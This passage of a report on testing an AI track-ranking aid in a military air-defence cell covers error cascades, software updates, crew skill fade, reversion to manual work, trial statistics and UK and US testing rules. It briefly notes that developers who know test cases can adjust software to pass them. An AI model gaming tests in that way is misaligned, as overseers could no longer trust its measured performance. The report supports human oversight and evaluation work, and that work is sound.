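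Lematta sorted 19 crews into three groups by performance. The strongest group overcame an average of 1.8 failures per mission and the weakest 1.1. Lematta also counted messages outside the targeting routine that were new in their content, sender or recipient. The strongest crews sent about 46 per mission, the middle group 22 and the weakest 36. Trying new ways of communicating may help a crew find a solution, but the weakest crews also did this often and still overcame fewer failures than the strongest.

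Grimm and colleagues measured how much each crew and its equipment changed their pattern of activity. They recorded the state of the messages, controls and aircraft every second, then calculated the variety of states in a moving two-minute window:

Entropy = −[sum of p × log₂ p over all states]

Here p is the share of the window spent in a given state. Entropy is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the system divides its time equally among four states. Entropy rose during failures, and it rose more during pilot failures than during display failures. During pilot failures, crews whose aircraft changed its pattern sooner also handled targets more efficiently. But the correlation of about −0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, and the researchers tested 192 correlations.

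The researchers' broader claim that flexible crews overcame more failures is harder to assess because the figures and the text in their published example conflict. The strong crew had lower determinism than the weak one (48 per cent against 54), which indicates less repetitive communication, but the text describes the strong crew as more rigid.

The later 30-crew experiment, whose training results Johnson and colleagues reported, included a link that failed in one direction. The photographer's messages no longer reached the pilot, but the pilot's still reached the photographer, so the pilot had no sign of a fault. The photographer had to notice the fault and send messages through the navigator. Grimm and colleagues found no significant relationship between how fast crews changed their pattern and how well they handled this failure. The fault had only one workaround, so finding that workaround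 may have mattered more than general flexibility.

The cell could have the same problem if the AI's list still arrived but the identities the officer entered no longer reached the AI. The list would keep changing, so it would appear to be working, but it would not take into account any identities entered after the fault began. A display of the last identity the AI had received would expose the fault.

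The 30 crews also faced a gradual power-down, in which their screens went dark one after another over five and a half minutes. The photographer could still get the picture if colleagues passed on the information in time. A planned shutdown of the cell's AI should similarly give the crew time to read out the ranking and write down any track that needs attention.

### How one error passes through the cell

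An error can start in one component and gain apparent support as it moves through the others. In the cell, it might happen like this:

1. The radar loses a friendly jet for ten seconds. The tracking software then joins the jet's old position to another aircraft ten kilometres away. The jet would have covered 2.5 kilometres in that time, but it now appears to have flown at 1,000 metres per second.
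2. The identification officer finds no flight plan that fits this speed and declares the track unknown.
3. The AI combines the high speed with the missing identity and ranks the track first.
4. The weapons controller sees the ranking and reports that a launcher is ready.
5. The data link passes the track to a neighbouring battery. When the data-link operator asks for a second opinion, the neighbours describe the same fast, unknown object.

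Because the tracking software made one mistaken connection, the commander now sees a fast, unidentified, top-ranked track, a ready launcher and an apparent confirmation from outside. Every later component worked correctly with the data it received. The radar operator has the best chance of catching the error because the radar display may show the jump in position, while the commander sees only the error's consequences.

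When the crew corrects a track in the cell, it also has to send the correction to everyone who received the track and ask them to confirm that they have replaced it. If the neighbouring battery keeps the old copy, the data link may send the error back.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes a similar combination of factors in the 2003 Tornado shooting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires developers to consider failures that cascade between connected systems. Testing each component separately would miss the failure in the example above, because only the tracking software made a mistake.

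*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, discusses the theory that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Small faults spread quickly in such systems, so a central authority needs to control them, but only people on the spot may understand the problem well enough to solve it. Its examples include a 1979 false alert of a major Soviet nuclear attack, which involved training data in the warning computers and a momentary circuit failure. The article argues that this theory pays too little attention to decisions made years earlier, when contractors design software with little input from its users. Both views matter for the cell, because better design could mark every simulated track so that no connected system treats it as real, but the crew would still need a way to stop an unforeseen error.

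### Why an update can make a sound procedure wrong

A procedure depends on how the software behaves, even where its text does not mention that behaviour. The cell checks its list when a different track enters the top three. If an update makes the list steadier, the top three may change three times an hour instead of 12. The cell then makes a quarter as many of these checks, although the written procedure has not changed.

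An update can also invalidate what the crew has learned about the AI. Suppose the old version often makes mistakes with slow aircraft, so the crew checks only those and catches half the errors. The new version is better overall but worse with fast tracks:

| Invented example | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 fast tracks | 2 | 12 |
| Errors in 100 slow tracks | 20 | 4 |
| Errors the crew catches | 10 | 2 |
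| Errors left | 12 | 14 |

The AI's own errors fall from 22 to 16, but more of them get past the crew. The cell as a whole could therefore become less accurate even though the developers truthfully report an improvement and the crew follows its procedure perfectly.

Not updating a system can be as dangerous as updating it. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which killed 28 soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. According to *Machine Failing*, a timing error made the system's tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for as long as they did without restarting it.

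New equipment can also lead people who were good at using the old equipment to make mistakes. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The US Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software. The navy's own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment.

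*Machine Failing* favours frequent software releases shaped by operators' feedback, partly because this approach worked well during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Frequent releases would shorten the wait for corrections like the one for Patriot, but the crew may have to relearn something after each one. Kahn and colleagues recommend keeping designs consistent across upgrades and explaining any design changes to existing users.

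After an update, the cell needs more than a list of new features. The developers could run recorded tracks through the old and new versions and show the crew which tracks changed rank most. This would also help reveal catastrophic forgetting, in which new training makes a model lose an ability it had before. British rules require tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update. The cell should install the new version between watches and keep the old one available. If the AI runs on a server that another organisation maintains, the crew also needs a guarantee that nobody will change it without notice.

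### How skills fade

A crew can work without the AI only if it still knows the old method. Before the AI arrived, the crew might have ranked 300 tracks aloud in a month. If it now does so only in a monthly drill with ten tracks, it gets a thirtieth of the practice. Checking the AI's list is also a different task from building one from four people's reports. Crew members who join later may never have learned the old method, so a refresher course will not be enough for them.

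*The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026) makes much the same argument as Bainbridge about operators who only approve a machine's actions, but it is an opinion article, not a study.

Research cited by Richard and colleagues links more automation to worse recovery when the automation fails, which offers some support for the idea that people lose manual skills. But people may also recover badly because they have lost track of the situation, even if their skills are intact. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to have people rely on the AI for a period, then give them the manual task from the start with full information. The Air France accident cannot show which cause is responsible either, because it had several causes.

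In the third aircraft experiment, performance rose over the ten missions despite a break of one or two weeks. This suggests that teams can retain newly learned teamwork over a short break. It does not show how long an experienced crew would remember a task that software had taken over.

These findings don't give a practice interval for an air-defence cell, so a unit would have to measure its own. It could test crews without the AI at two, four or eight weeks after their last practice without it, recording how long they take to rank the tracks and how many errors they make. Each crew should take only one test, because the test is also practice. If crews pass at four weeks but fail at eight, a drill every four weeks is a reasonable start. The unit should score the spoken reports and the threat judgements separately, since one skill may fade faster than the other.

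### Going back to work without the AI

Reversion means going back to working without the AI component. The cell's rewritten procedure already has two signals for reversion: two disputed lists in five minutes, and a warning that the AI has lost a data source. The crew should add three more: a list more than ten seconds old, an entered identity the AI has not acknowledged, and any behaviour the crew cannot explain after an update.

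The commander should normally order reversion, but a commander who is busy with an engagement may give the order too late. One solution is to let the data-link operator switch the list off when an agreed signal appears, but let only the commander switch it back on. A junior operator can then act on a fault without first having to persuade anyone. However, switching off the list during a mass attack could leave the crew with more tracks than it can discuss. The commander might therefore decide before the watch that, above a certain number of tracks, the crew will keep the list and ignore only the part affected by the fault.

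Orders for such a partial reversion need precise wording. Breaking Defense (2017) calls the area between manual control and full, reliable automation a "dangerous middle ground". Unlike the order that Hawley blames for the F/A-18 shooting, an order to "go manual" should therefore name which functions are now off and which are still running. A crew member should read the order back.

Someone also has to decide when to restore the AI. After a short loss of the link, the cell's commander might switch the list back on once its top tracks match the crew's own ranking. Unexplained wrong output is more serious. If a system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the UK Ministry of Defence requires users to take it out of service until the appropriate level of authority has reviewed it. After such output, the commander should therefore not restore the list just because it looks right again.

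The ministry also wants training to include unusual situations that strain the human-machine team and trigger reversion. Instructors could introduce all four kinds of event without warning during a simulated attack. Drills in which the screen just goes blank would leave out the hardest part, recognising a fault. Instructors should record how long the crew takes to notice the fault and how long it then takes to agree on a correct ranking.

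Training also has to teach crews when to stop trying to correct a failing AI. While preparing their experiment, Johnson and colleagues compared the three most and three least effective crews from the previous one and concluded that people had to persist with a failing machine pilot. This made sense because nobody else could fly the aircraft. The cell, however, can rank tracks without its AI, so repeated attempts to correct the AI's list could waste time the crew needs for the old procedure.

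The old steps require five people. If they discuss each track for 30 seconds, 20 tracks take 10 minutes. In a cell of four, the identification officer might also have to question the neighbours. If this raises the time to 45 seconds per track, 20 tracks take 15 minutes. A sixth person would save little time because only one person can usefully speak at once.

These times are invented, but a unit can measure its own times before it removes a post. The unit should not count on neighbouring batteries to take the excess tracks, because batteries that use the same server at headquarters will all lose their lists at the same time.

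## Measuring the changes in trials with real crews

A unit could measure in an afternoon how long its crew takes to rank 20 tracks aloud. Finding out whether an AI component makes the crew better at its job would take much longer, because that depends partly on how often the crew catches the AI's errors, and a good AI makes few. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that the department's measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature" and that questionnaires about users' opinions are not enough. The guidebook does not cover decision aids that take no physical action, such as the cell's ranked list, but they raise the same difficulties.

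Crews' time is the scarcest resource in these trials, so it makes sense to first answer as many questions as possible with methods that take less of it.

### From observation to the field

| Stage | In the invented cell | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the present work | An analyst sits through several watches and notes who tells whom what | Unwritten habits, and times for later comparison | How the crew will behave with the AI |
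| Predict the changes | Operators, analysts and developers list what each person will do, hear and stop hearing | Tasks without an owner, likely overloads | Which predictions are right; effects nobody thought of |
| Walk through the new procedure at a table | The crew talks through recorded attacks with printed lists | Missing steps, conflicting orders, unclear wording | Real timing, stress, automation bias |
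| Run simulator trials | Crews handle the same attacks with and without the AI | Errors, workload, reliance and recovery, over repeated runs | Weeks of fatigue, faults of the real network, fear |
| Run a field trial | A crew works at its own battery with live radar | Fit with the real room, network and neighbours | Rare events, and errors too dangerous to plant |

For the first stage, the National Academies recommend field observation and interviews with people who do the work. Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich (2026), in *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management*, describe how they did this at the German Aerospace Center for an AI that will help fighter pilots manage missions with drones. They interviewed German Air Force pilots, sat in on mission-management courses and mapped the job from its purposes down to its details. They found that pilots still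 plan with pencil and paper, and can switch plans during a mission only if somebody has prepared the alternative beforehand. An AI that offers new plans in flight would therefore give pilots a decision they hardly ever face today.

Sometimes researchers have no crew to observe. Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Interaction Metrics and Models for Next Generation Combat Vehicle Concepts*, studied a planned US Army unit in which seven people in one vehicle would also control two robotic vehicles. Because they had neither the vehicles nor an experienced crew, they interviewed two majors about existing armoured vehicles and inferred from their answers which messages the new crew would need. Two officers' accounts are a reasonable start for a list of messages, but they cannot show how often crews depart from the procedure.

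For the prediction stage, the Department of Defense lists system-theoretic process analysis among its methods for human-machine teams. Analysts draw who controls what, then ask what would happen if each order or report were missing, wrong, badly timed or cut short. For the cell's call of "list disputed", this produces four cases:

- The operator misses a bad list and stays silent.
- The operator disputes a list that is correct.
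- The call comes after the launch.
- The crew goes back to the list while the fault persists.

The analysts can turn each case into a simulator scenario. They should also write down numerical predictions before the trial, for example that the data-link operator will volunteer a third fewer facts. Otherwise they could fit an explanation to any result afterwards.

A table walk-through of the cell's procedure might expose a question its writers overlooked, such as whether the ten seconds for checking the list start when the officer enters an identity or when the list changes. At a similar stage, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues showed pilots a mock-up of their display in a workshop. The pilots liked the icons and progress bars that summarised each plan, but they found the risk information too detailed and wanted a map-based view instead of a text schedule.

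These opinions took little effort to collect and came early, when the display was still easy to change, but they are preferences rather than evidence of performance. The pilots also wanted the drones to fly as autonomously as possible to reduce their workload, though this could also reduce the pilots' situation awareness.

Holland, Whitaker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Integrating Human-AI Teaming into Modeling and Simulation* that the military distinguishes three kinds of simulation. In a live simulation real people operate real equipment, in a virtual one real people operate simulated equipment, and in a constructive one both are simulated. They would add the AI as a separate participant and always use the actual software, because a simpler imitation cannot represent its true performance. That would rule out a shortcut used in several of the Arizona experiments, in which a person posed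 as the software pilot.

The stages can also overlap. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) tells operational testers to combine live equipment with simulation so they can explore failures safely. The cell's crew could sit at its own consoles while a computer adds simulated missiles to the radar feed. The testers should physically disconnect the launchers because, by Hawley's account, a standby setting did not keep the F/A-18 from being shot down.

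A field trial is still necessary, as the failure of the eye-disease software in Thai clinics showed. According to the National Academies, the researchers who studied that failure wanted field research before and alongside the technical tests. If testers leave field trials until last, they may find a problem when there is no money left to fix it.

### What to measure

| What may change | Instrument | How to score it | Main weakness |
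|---|---|---|---|
| Mission result | The scenario log | Share of dangerous tracks stopped; number of friendly or civilian tracks fired at | Luck can hide bad work |
| Time | Time stamps | Seconds from a track's appearance to a correct decision | Rewards haste if read alone |
| Workload | NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire after each run | Six ratings from 0 to 100, averaged for each person | People rate from memory |
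| Situation awareness | Situation awareness global assessment technique: testers freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask questions | Share of answers that match the simulator's record | Freezes interrupt the work, and the questions hint at what to watch |
| Message patterns | Time-stamped recordings | Facts volunteered for each question asked; determinism | Silent reading leaves no trace |
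| Non-technical skills | Behavioural markers, modelled on the airlines' NOTECHS system | Two trained raters score each marker from very poor to very good | Raters may disagree |
| Reliance on right and wrong advice | Planted advice of both kinds | Share of errors corrected; share of correct answers overturned | Crews may start to expect errors |
| Recovery from failure | A planted failure | Seconds to notice it, then seconds to reach a correct ranking | A crew is fully surprised only once |

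The team-accuracy formula uses the two reliance scores directly. No single measure in the table is enough, because a crew can improve on one and get worse on another. For example, the crew misled by the friendly jet's faulty track could have had excellent message patterns while preparing to shoot the jet down.

A crew's average workload score can hide one overloaded member. If four people rate their workload at 40 and the identification officer rates it at 90, the average is only 50. Huang and colleagues use the example of one overloaded person becoming a bottleneck for the whole team. Testers should therefore report the highest individual score as well as the average.

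Raters can also seem to agree more than they do. Suppose two raters each score 80 per cent of behaviours as good and the rest as poor. They would agree on 68 per cent by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 80 per cent, they have achieved 12 of the 32 percentage points available above chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement above chance, is 0.375 (12 ÷ 32), which most researchers would consider too low. More rater training or more concrete markers would remedy this.

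The table leaves out how well the crew understands the AI. Under the manual on operational testing, testers should evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and whether they recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. In the cell, a tester could briefly hide the list and ask each person which track will be at the top. The National Academies describe such prediction tasks, but note that researchers have produced many competing measures of trust and understanding whose reliability nobody has yet established.

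### The Defense Department's 13 concepts

In 2024 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office issued a framework for testing human systems integration in AI. It groups 13 concepts under the four steps of the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, a model of decision-making by the US Air Force officer John Boyd. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises what test planners should do about each. Applied to the cell, seven of the concepts would work like this:

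- **Calibrated trust:** compare the crew's trust with how well the list actually performs, separately for fast and slow tracks.
- **Explainability:** find out whether an explanation helps the crew to spot a wrong ranking.
- **Emergence:** let crews and software play freely, without a script, and follow up any behaviour that nobody planned.
- **Workload:** measure it on normal runs and, within safety limits, when something has gone wrong.
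- **Function allocation:** require the programme to submit its division of tasks for evaluation.
- **Usability:** test single screens during development and the whole connected system later.
- **Training quality:** test the training on representative service members, not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews.

The office found no ready-made measure for explainability or emergence, and it wants new survey scales for several other concepts. Testers who use the framework will therefore have to develop part of their method themselves.

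Its advice on data is more immediately useful. For each concept it suggests behavioural tests, surveys and interviews, and it recommends linking all three for each person. Suppose the data-link operators in two crews both say "list agrees" to a list with a planted error. The first gives the software a low trust rating and explains afterwards that the commander seemed to have decided already. The second gives it a high rating and admits to not having looked. The first crew has a leadership problem and the second has automation bias, but testers would miss this if they averaged each kind of data over all the operators. Testers should identify people by code numbers, because a junior operator may not criticise the commander in an interview that the commander can trace.

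According to the framework, its concepts are not sufficient for true teamwork. A tester could apply most of the seven concepts above to one person at one screen. Five people could each have calibrated trust and a manageable workload and still fail to tell each other what they know. The cell's testers would therefore also need to measure message patterns and non-technical skills.

### Designing the trial

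Baseline crews do the same task without the AI. They should use the old six steps and receive as much coaching as the crews with the AI, or the trial will partly measure the effect of the coaching. A third group could use a version of the rewritten procedure without the software. The data-link operator would check a spoken ranking against the earlier reports and call "agrees" or "disputed". If this group improved as much as the crews with the AI, the unit could get the same benefit without buying the AI.

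Testers should choose crews at random from the units that will receive the system, because volunteers tend to like new technology and commanders tend to send their best people to a trial that visitors will watch. Some crews should include a newcomer, as crews in regular service do.

Crews need to practice until their results stop improving, perhaps until three runs in a row show no gain. But practice also builds trust, and a trial with only ten ranked lists can't reveal automation bias that sets in after fifty correct ones. At least one session should therefore last a full watch, with a long series of correct lists before the first planted error.

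The errors that testers plant in the cell should include dangerous tracks that the list ranks too low and friendly aircraft that it ranks too high. Testers also need correct rankings that look wrong, to see whether the crew disputes them needlessly. The best errors to plant are mistakes the AI has made on recorded attacks, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

Testers have to compromise on how many AI errors to plant in each run. An AI that gets 95 per cent of tracks right makes, on average, one error in a run with 20 tracks. Testers could plant ten errors in a run to collect data faster, but the crew would soon learn that the list is unreliable and check it more carefully than they would in service.

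Some runs should force the crew to go back to working without the AI. The list could freeze during a mass attack, or the software could lose a data source while the commander is approving an engagement. The run should continue until the AI comes back, because the crew also has to decide when to trust it again. The order of the failures should vary between crews, unlike in the third aircraft experiment.

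The software must stay the same throughout the trial, so later updates need their own tests. The National Academies call for user testing before each update, particularly when it changes what people see or how the system behaves. A unit cannot assemble 20 crews every month, but it could give a few crews only the recorded attacks that the old and new versions rank most differently.

### How many crews are enough?

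Suppose a run counts as a failure if the crew fires at a friendly aircraft or lets a missile through. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p) to the power n. The highest rate that the trial cannot exclude at 95 per cent confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent runs, all without failure | True failure rate could still be as high as |
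|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Twenty perfect runs sound convincing, yet they are compatible with a crew that fails about one time in seven.

The runs also have to be independent, and five runs by the same crew are not. If its data-link operator never speaks up, that will affect all five. Statisticians express this resemblance as a within-crew correlation, from 0 (a crew's runs are no more alike than those of different crews) to 1 (every run by a crew gives the same result). For k crews doing m runs each, with correlation r:

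Equivalent independent runs = k × m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

For 20 crews, five runs each and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 ÷ 2.2, or about 45.

| Trial (correlation 0.3) | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 crews, 20 runs each | 100 | 15 |
| 20 crews, 5 runs each | 100 | 45 |
| 20 crews, 10 runs each | 200 | 54 |
| 40 crews, 5 runs each | 200 | 91 |

Adding crews provides much more information than adding runs with the same crews. Assuming a correlation of 0.3 between runs by the same crew, 20 crews can never provide more information than about 67 independent runs, however often they repeat the exercise. If there are no failures in the equivalent of 45 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be about 6 per cent. These figures are approximate. Testers have to take the correlation from earlier trials because a trial without failures cannot be used to estimate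 it.

A trial with twenty crews of five would need 100 people. Helmer and colleagues think that testers of most systems can get tens of participants at best, whereas testing the AI itself may need a massive number of cases. Forty people would make eight crews. If each crew did five runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 15 per cent.

Comparing two groups takes even more crews. Suppose baseline crews miss a dangerous track in 20 per cent of runs and crews with the AI miss one in 10 per cent. An 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level would require about 199 independent runs in each group. Because runs by the same crew are correlated, a trial with five runs per crew would need 88 five-person crews in each group, or 880 people altogether.

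Reliance is somewhat easier to measure, because each run can contain more than one planted error. If 20 crews each meet six errors and correct 70 per cent of them, the same assumptions give a range of roughly 57 to 83 per cent for the true rate. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a crew that catches most errors from one that catches hardly any, but too wide to distinguish a rate of 70 per cent from one of 60 per cent.

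All these calculations apply only to the situations in the trial, so a hundred runs of one attack are good evidence only about that attack. According to the guidebook on autonomous systems, repeating identical conditions shows how much results vary but covers few of the possible combinations of weather, terrain, threats and teammates, which can number in the billions or trillions.

### Simulated users

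Simulated crews do not yet seem able to replace real ones in trials. They would help when people are scarce, and could work through thousands of attacks overnight, including ones too dangerous or expensive to stage. But in 2024 Helmer wrote that effective modelling was highly desirable but not achievable "in any validated manner", and in 2025 Holland and colleagues found that current simulations lack the fidelity to represent teams of people and AI. According to the department's 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, modelling and simulation are not yet ready for testing AI under realistic mission conditions.

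Language models have improved a great deal since then, and today's could probably produce the dialogue for all five of the cell's roles, but the missing part was validation. A simulated operator is useful for measuring reliance only if it overlooks the same errors as a real one. Software doesn't get bored, so it will check the fiftieth list as carefully as the first. If programmers make it skip a third of the checks, the trial will only reproduce that assumption. A simulated officer built on a similar model to the ranking AI might also share its blind spots, making the crew look worse than it is, or share its reasoning and find its explanations clearer than a person would.

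Testers could in principle validate a simulation of crews against a trial with real ones. Before the trial, they would put simulated crews through the same runs and record the simulation's predictions, for instance that crews will correct 70 per cent of one type of error and 30 per cent of another. If the real crews' results come close to several such predictions, the testers can have some confidence in the simulation for similar scenarios. If the real crews had only ever worked in a classroom, the testers would have much less reason to trust the simulation for a mass attack at the end of a three-week deployment.

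Even without validation, simulated crews can reveal steps that contradict each other and moments when three people need to speak at once. They can also help to choose scenarios for the real trial, but they do not count toward the number of crews in the calculations above.

### Releasing the system in stages

The guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends a limited rollout or tests with selected users to reduce risk, followed by continuous monitoring with thresholds that trigger intervention. For the cell, the software could first run at a few batteries, recording its rankings without showing them to the crews. This would test the AI on thousands of real tracks, many of which the unit can identify later. Because the crews would not see the rankings, the test would not affect them or show how they rely on the list. Crews at a few batteries could then see the list on quiet watches, and other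 batteries could follow if the results were good.

Staged release tests the system with real crews on real networks over months of use, which no simulator trial does. Its main weakness for a weapon system is that the important events are rare. Six months of peacetime watches may include many airliners and no missiles, so a good record is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a mass attack. The Army made a similar mistake after 1991, when it read too much into the record of Patriot's automatic mode.

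The thresholds should cover both a sudden rise in disputed lists and a fall to zero. A sudden rise is a reason to intervene, while a fall to zero should prompt a check for automation bias, which the unit could do by planting an error during a drill. The manual requires operational testers to support monitoring after release, with ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

### Stronger evidence from fewer crews

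The largest reduction in the number of crews needed comes from having each crew work both with and without the AI. A strong crew then scores higher in both conditions, so its strength cancels out in the comparison. If the AI halves the missed tracks, as in the earlier example, but each crew does six runs, separate groups would need about 166 crews in total. If every crew did three runs with the AI and three without, about 47 could be enough, provided that crews keep the same strengths and weaknesses in both conditions. Half the crews should start with the AI and half without it, unlike in DASH 1, where the AI always came second. A crew that has used the list may still keep some of the habits it learned with it, which would make its later runs without the AI a less reliable baseline.

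Testers can also learn more from each run by recording how long crews take to respond. Two crews that notice a frozen list both pass a yes-or-no test, but it matters whether they took five seconds or fifty. Testers usually need fewer crews to detect a difference in response times than a difference in how often rare failures occur.

Computers can do part of the testing without crews. The guidebook on autonomous systems describes automated searches for the conditions under which a model's output changes rapidly. For the cell, software could vary the recorded attacks a million times and find the versions where a small change in speed or heading moves a track from first place to ninth. The crews would then spend their limited time on those cases. They would fail more often in such a trial than in ordinary service, so testers should not report the failure rate as an estimate of normal performance.

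Small trials are much better at exposing a bad procedure than at proving a good one safe. Suppose eight crews each face one frozen list and six fail to notice it within a minute. The 95 per cent range for the true failure rate is about 35 to 97 per cent, and even 35 per cent would be unacceptable. If all eight notice it in time, the calculation that gave an upper limit of 14 per cent for 20 runs gives 31 per cent, so nearly a third of crews might still miss it.

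## Official requirements and the decision to deploy

Even when all eight crews in a trial succeed, someone has to decide whether that evidence is good enough to deploy the system. Richard and colleagues point out that this decision usually belongs to an authority outside the test organisation, which weighs the test results against operational need, cost and schedule. British and American rules specify some of the evidence this authority should have, but leave much of the judgement to the people applying them.

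### What JSP 936 makes compulsory

The main British document is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers software that develops courses of action or supports other decisions, so it would apply to the cell's ranking AI. In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as possible.

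| Subject | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | Apply a recognised approach throughout the system's life, including updates | Give it enough resources and make it part of software development |
| Users | Involve them in development and testing, including tests after the AI is retrained | Design displays that help them understand the system's behaviour |
| Function allocation | Analyse it in every mode and at every level of autonomy | Plan for changes in staffing, organisation and skills |
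| Training | Train and supervise staff until they are competent | Consider how users will learn to calibrate their trust |
| Advice to operators | No specific rule | Identify other sources of information and where they come from |
| Performance in service | Monitor it at an "appropriate rate" | Have an expert check output that supports important or risky decisions |

The function allocation analysis must show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. The cell needs more than one allocation because its crew works differently on a quiet watch, in a mass attack and after losing the data link. A project team that analysed only the quiet watch would not meet this requirement.

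The directive calls training for edge cases and for reversion "essential" but uses neither "must" nor "should", so a project team could dispute whether it is compulsory. The rule on alternative sources of information is only a recommendation, although an independent source is often the crew's only way to discover that the AI is wrong.

The level of approval depends on a risk rating. Critical and severe risks go to the ministry's second permanent under secretary (a senior civil servant) or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. The organisation that runs the project can approve moderate and minor risks.

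The rating assumes that the controls on a risk are in place and working as intended. The cell's main control is a person checking a list, and this check may catch only 70 per cent of errors. Suppose the risk of firing at a friendly aircraft is severe without the check and moderate with it. The lower rating would move the decision from the top of the ministry to a single organisation. The people who set the rating should therefore see the trial results first.

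### Why the British rules are hard to apply

For military equipment, JSP 936 makes the human factors process in JSP 912 compulsory. According to a footnote, JSP 912, its defence standard and its technical guides do not specifically address AI. A project team could probably follow that process carefully, measuring workload and testing every screen, without finding out how often a crew corrects a wrong ranking.

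The cover note describes the directive as, in many ways, "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. This is probably better than a rule that everyone pretends to follow, but it means that a system can enter service with known gaps. An approving authority should ask for a list of unmet requirements and a date for meeting each one.

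In June 2026 Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow published *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, a review of the requirements in JSP 936. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they identify eight difficult areas, including the adequacy and management of evidence, human-AI interaction and ethics. They conclude that the directive provides a foundation for governance but needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Because they interpreted the directive's text and did not follow projects that tried to comply with it, their review shows where problems are likely but not how often they occur.

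CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that an AI system that tested well can fail six months into use because the data, the enemy or the task has changed. The directive requires monitoring at an "appropriate rate", which could mean every hour or every year. Somebody has to turn that into an instruction for the cell, such as comparing a sample of rankings each week with what the tracks turned out to be.

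The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that each of the ministry's component organisations has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a project passes from developers to an operational unit, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk. This prevents developers from handing over the software without anyone accepting the risk. At the time of publication, however, the ministry had no set competency profiles for AI-specific roles, so the directive does not establish what such an officer needs to know.

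Cockburn also worked on a method that could supply some of the missing evidence. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose that designers look for failures between people and AI before anyone builds the system:

1. Draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side.
2. Mark each point where one passes something to the other.
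3. Check each point against a general list of failures, such as inaccurate, biased or unstable output.
4. Rewrite the relevant failures for the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

One hypothetical example is an AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. It is based on an incident in December 2023, when an overloaded controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. If the AI's recommendation is too hard to understand in time, the controller may rely on the software too little and start ignoring it, or rely on it too much and follow the recommendation without understanding it.

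The method would reveal a similar weakness in the cell. Suppose two tracks have danger scores of 70 and 69, and small changes in the radar data make them swap places every few seconds. The data-link operator could not finish checking one list before the next appeared. Larwood and colleagues recommend hysteresis for such cases, meaning the output changes only when the input has moved by a set margin. The software might swap the tracks only when the lower-ranked one leads by five points. This would steady the list but also delay a real change, so the margin needs testing with crews. Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on one invented system and give no evidence that it finds more failures than other methods.

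### The American rules

In December 2024, the US Department of Defense issued DoD Manual 5000.101, which sets binding requirements for the department's organisations on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The test strategy must explain how testers will evaluate the human-machine team. The programme manager must set criteria that trigger more testing after the system enters service. Testers must also reserve independent test data that the developers never see, because developers who know the test cases can adjust the software to pass them.

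The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to generative AI, which has advanced fastest, or to reinforcement learning and other advanced types, because the department considered its test procedures for them immature. It would therefore cover a ranking AI trained on labelled tracks, but not a language model that explains the rankings to the crew, or Claude, which US Central Command used in the war with Iran. Other testing rules may still apply to such software. The department intends to update the manual as test procedures mature, so a project team should confirm which version is in force before it plans a trial.

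The Department of Defense's two 2025 guidebooks are advisory, and the one on autonomous systems states that it "is not a directive". It also acknowledges that measures for human-autonomy teams are immature. This weakens the binding manual, which requires programmes to evaluate such teams even though they lack a complete set of measures. In the same guidebook, the department warns that requirements for autonomous systems are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test. A requirement that the cell's AI should "support effective teamwork" would be untestable, but testers could check whether "crews correct at least 70 per cent of planted errors".

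Even good rules have little effect if project teams don't see them when they need them. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an invented AI project and an invented conventional software project through the planning stage of the department's main route for buying software. At each step, they checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support. The rules supported modular development and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no direction on training data, tracing a model's history, deciding when to retrain it and managing a gradual loss of performance.

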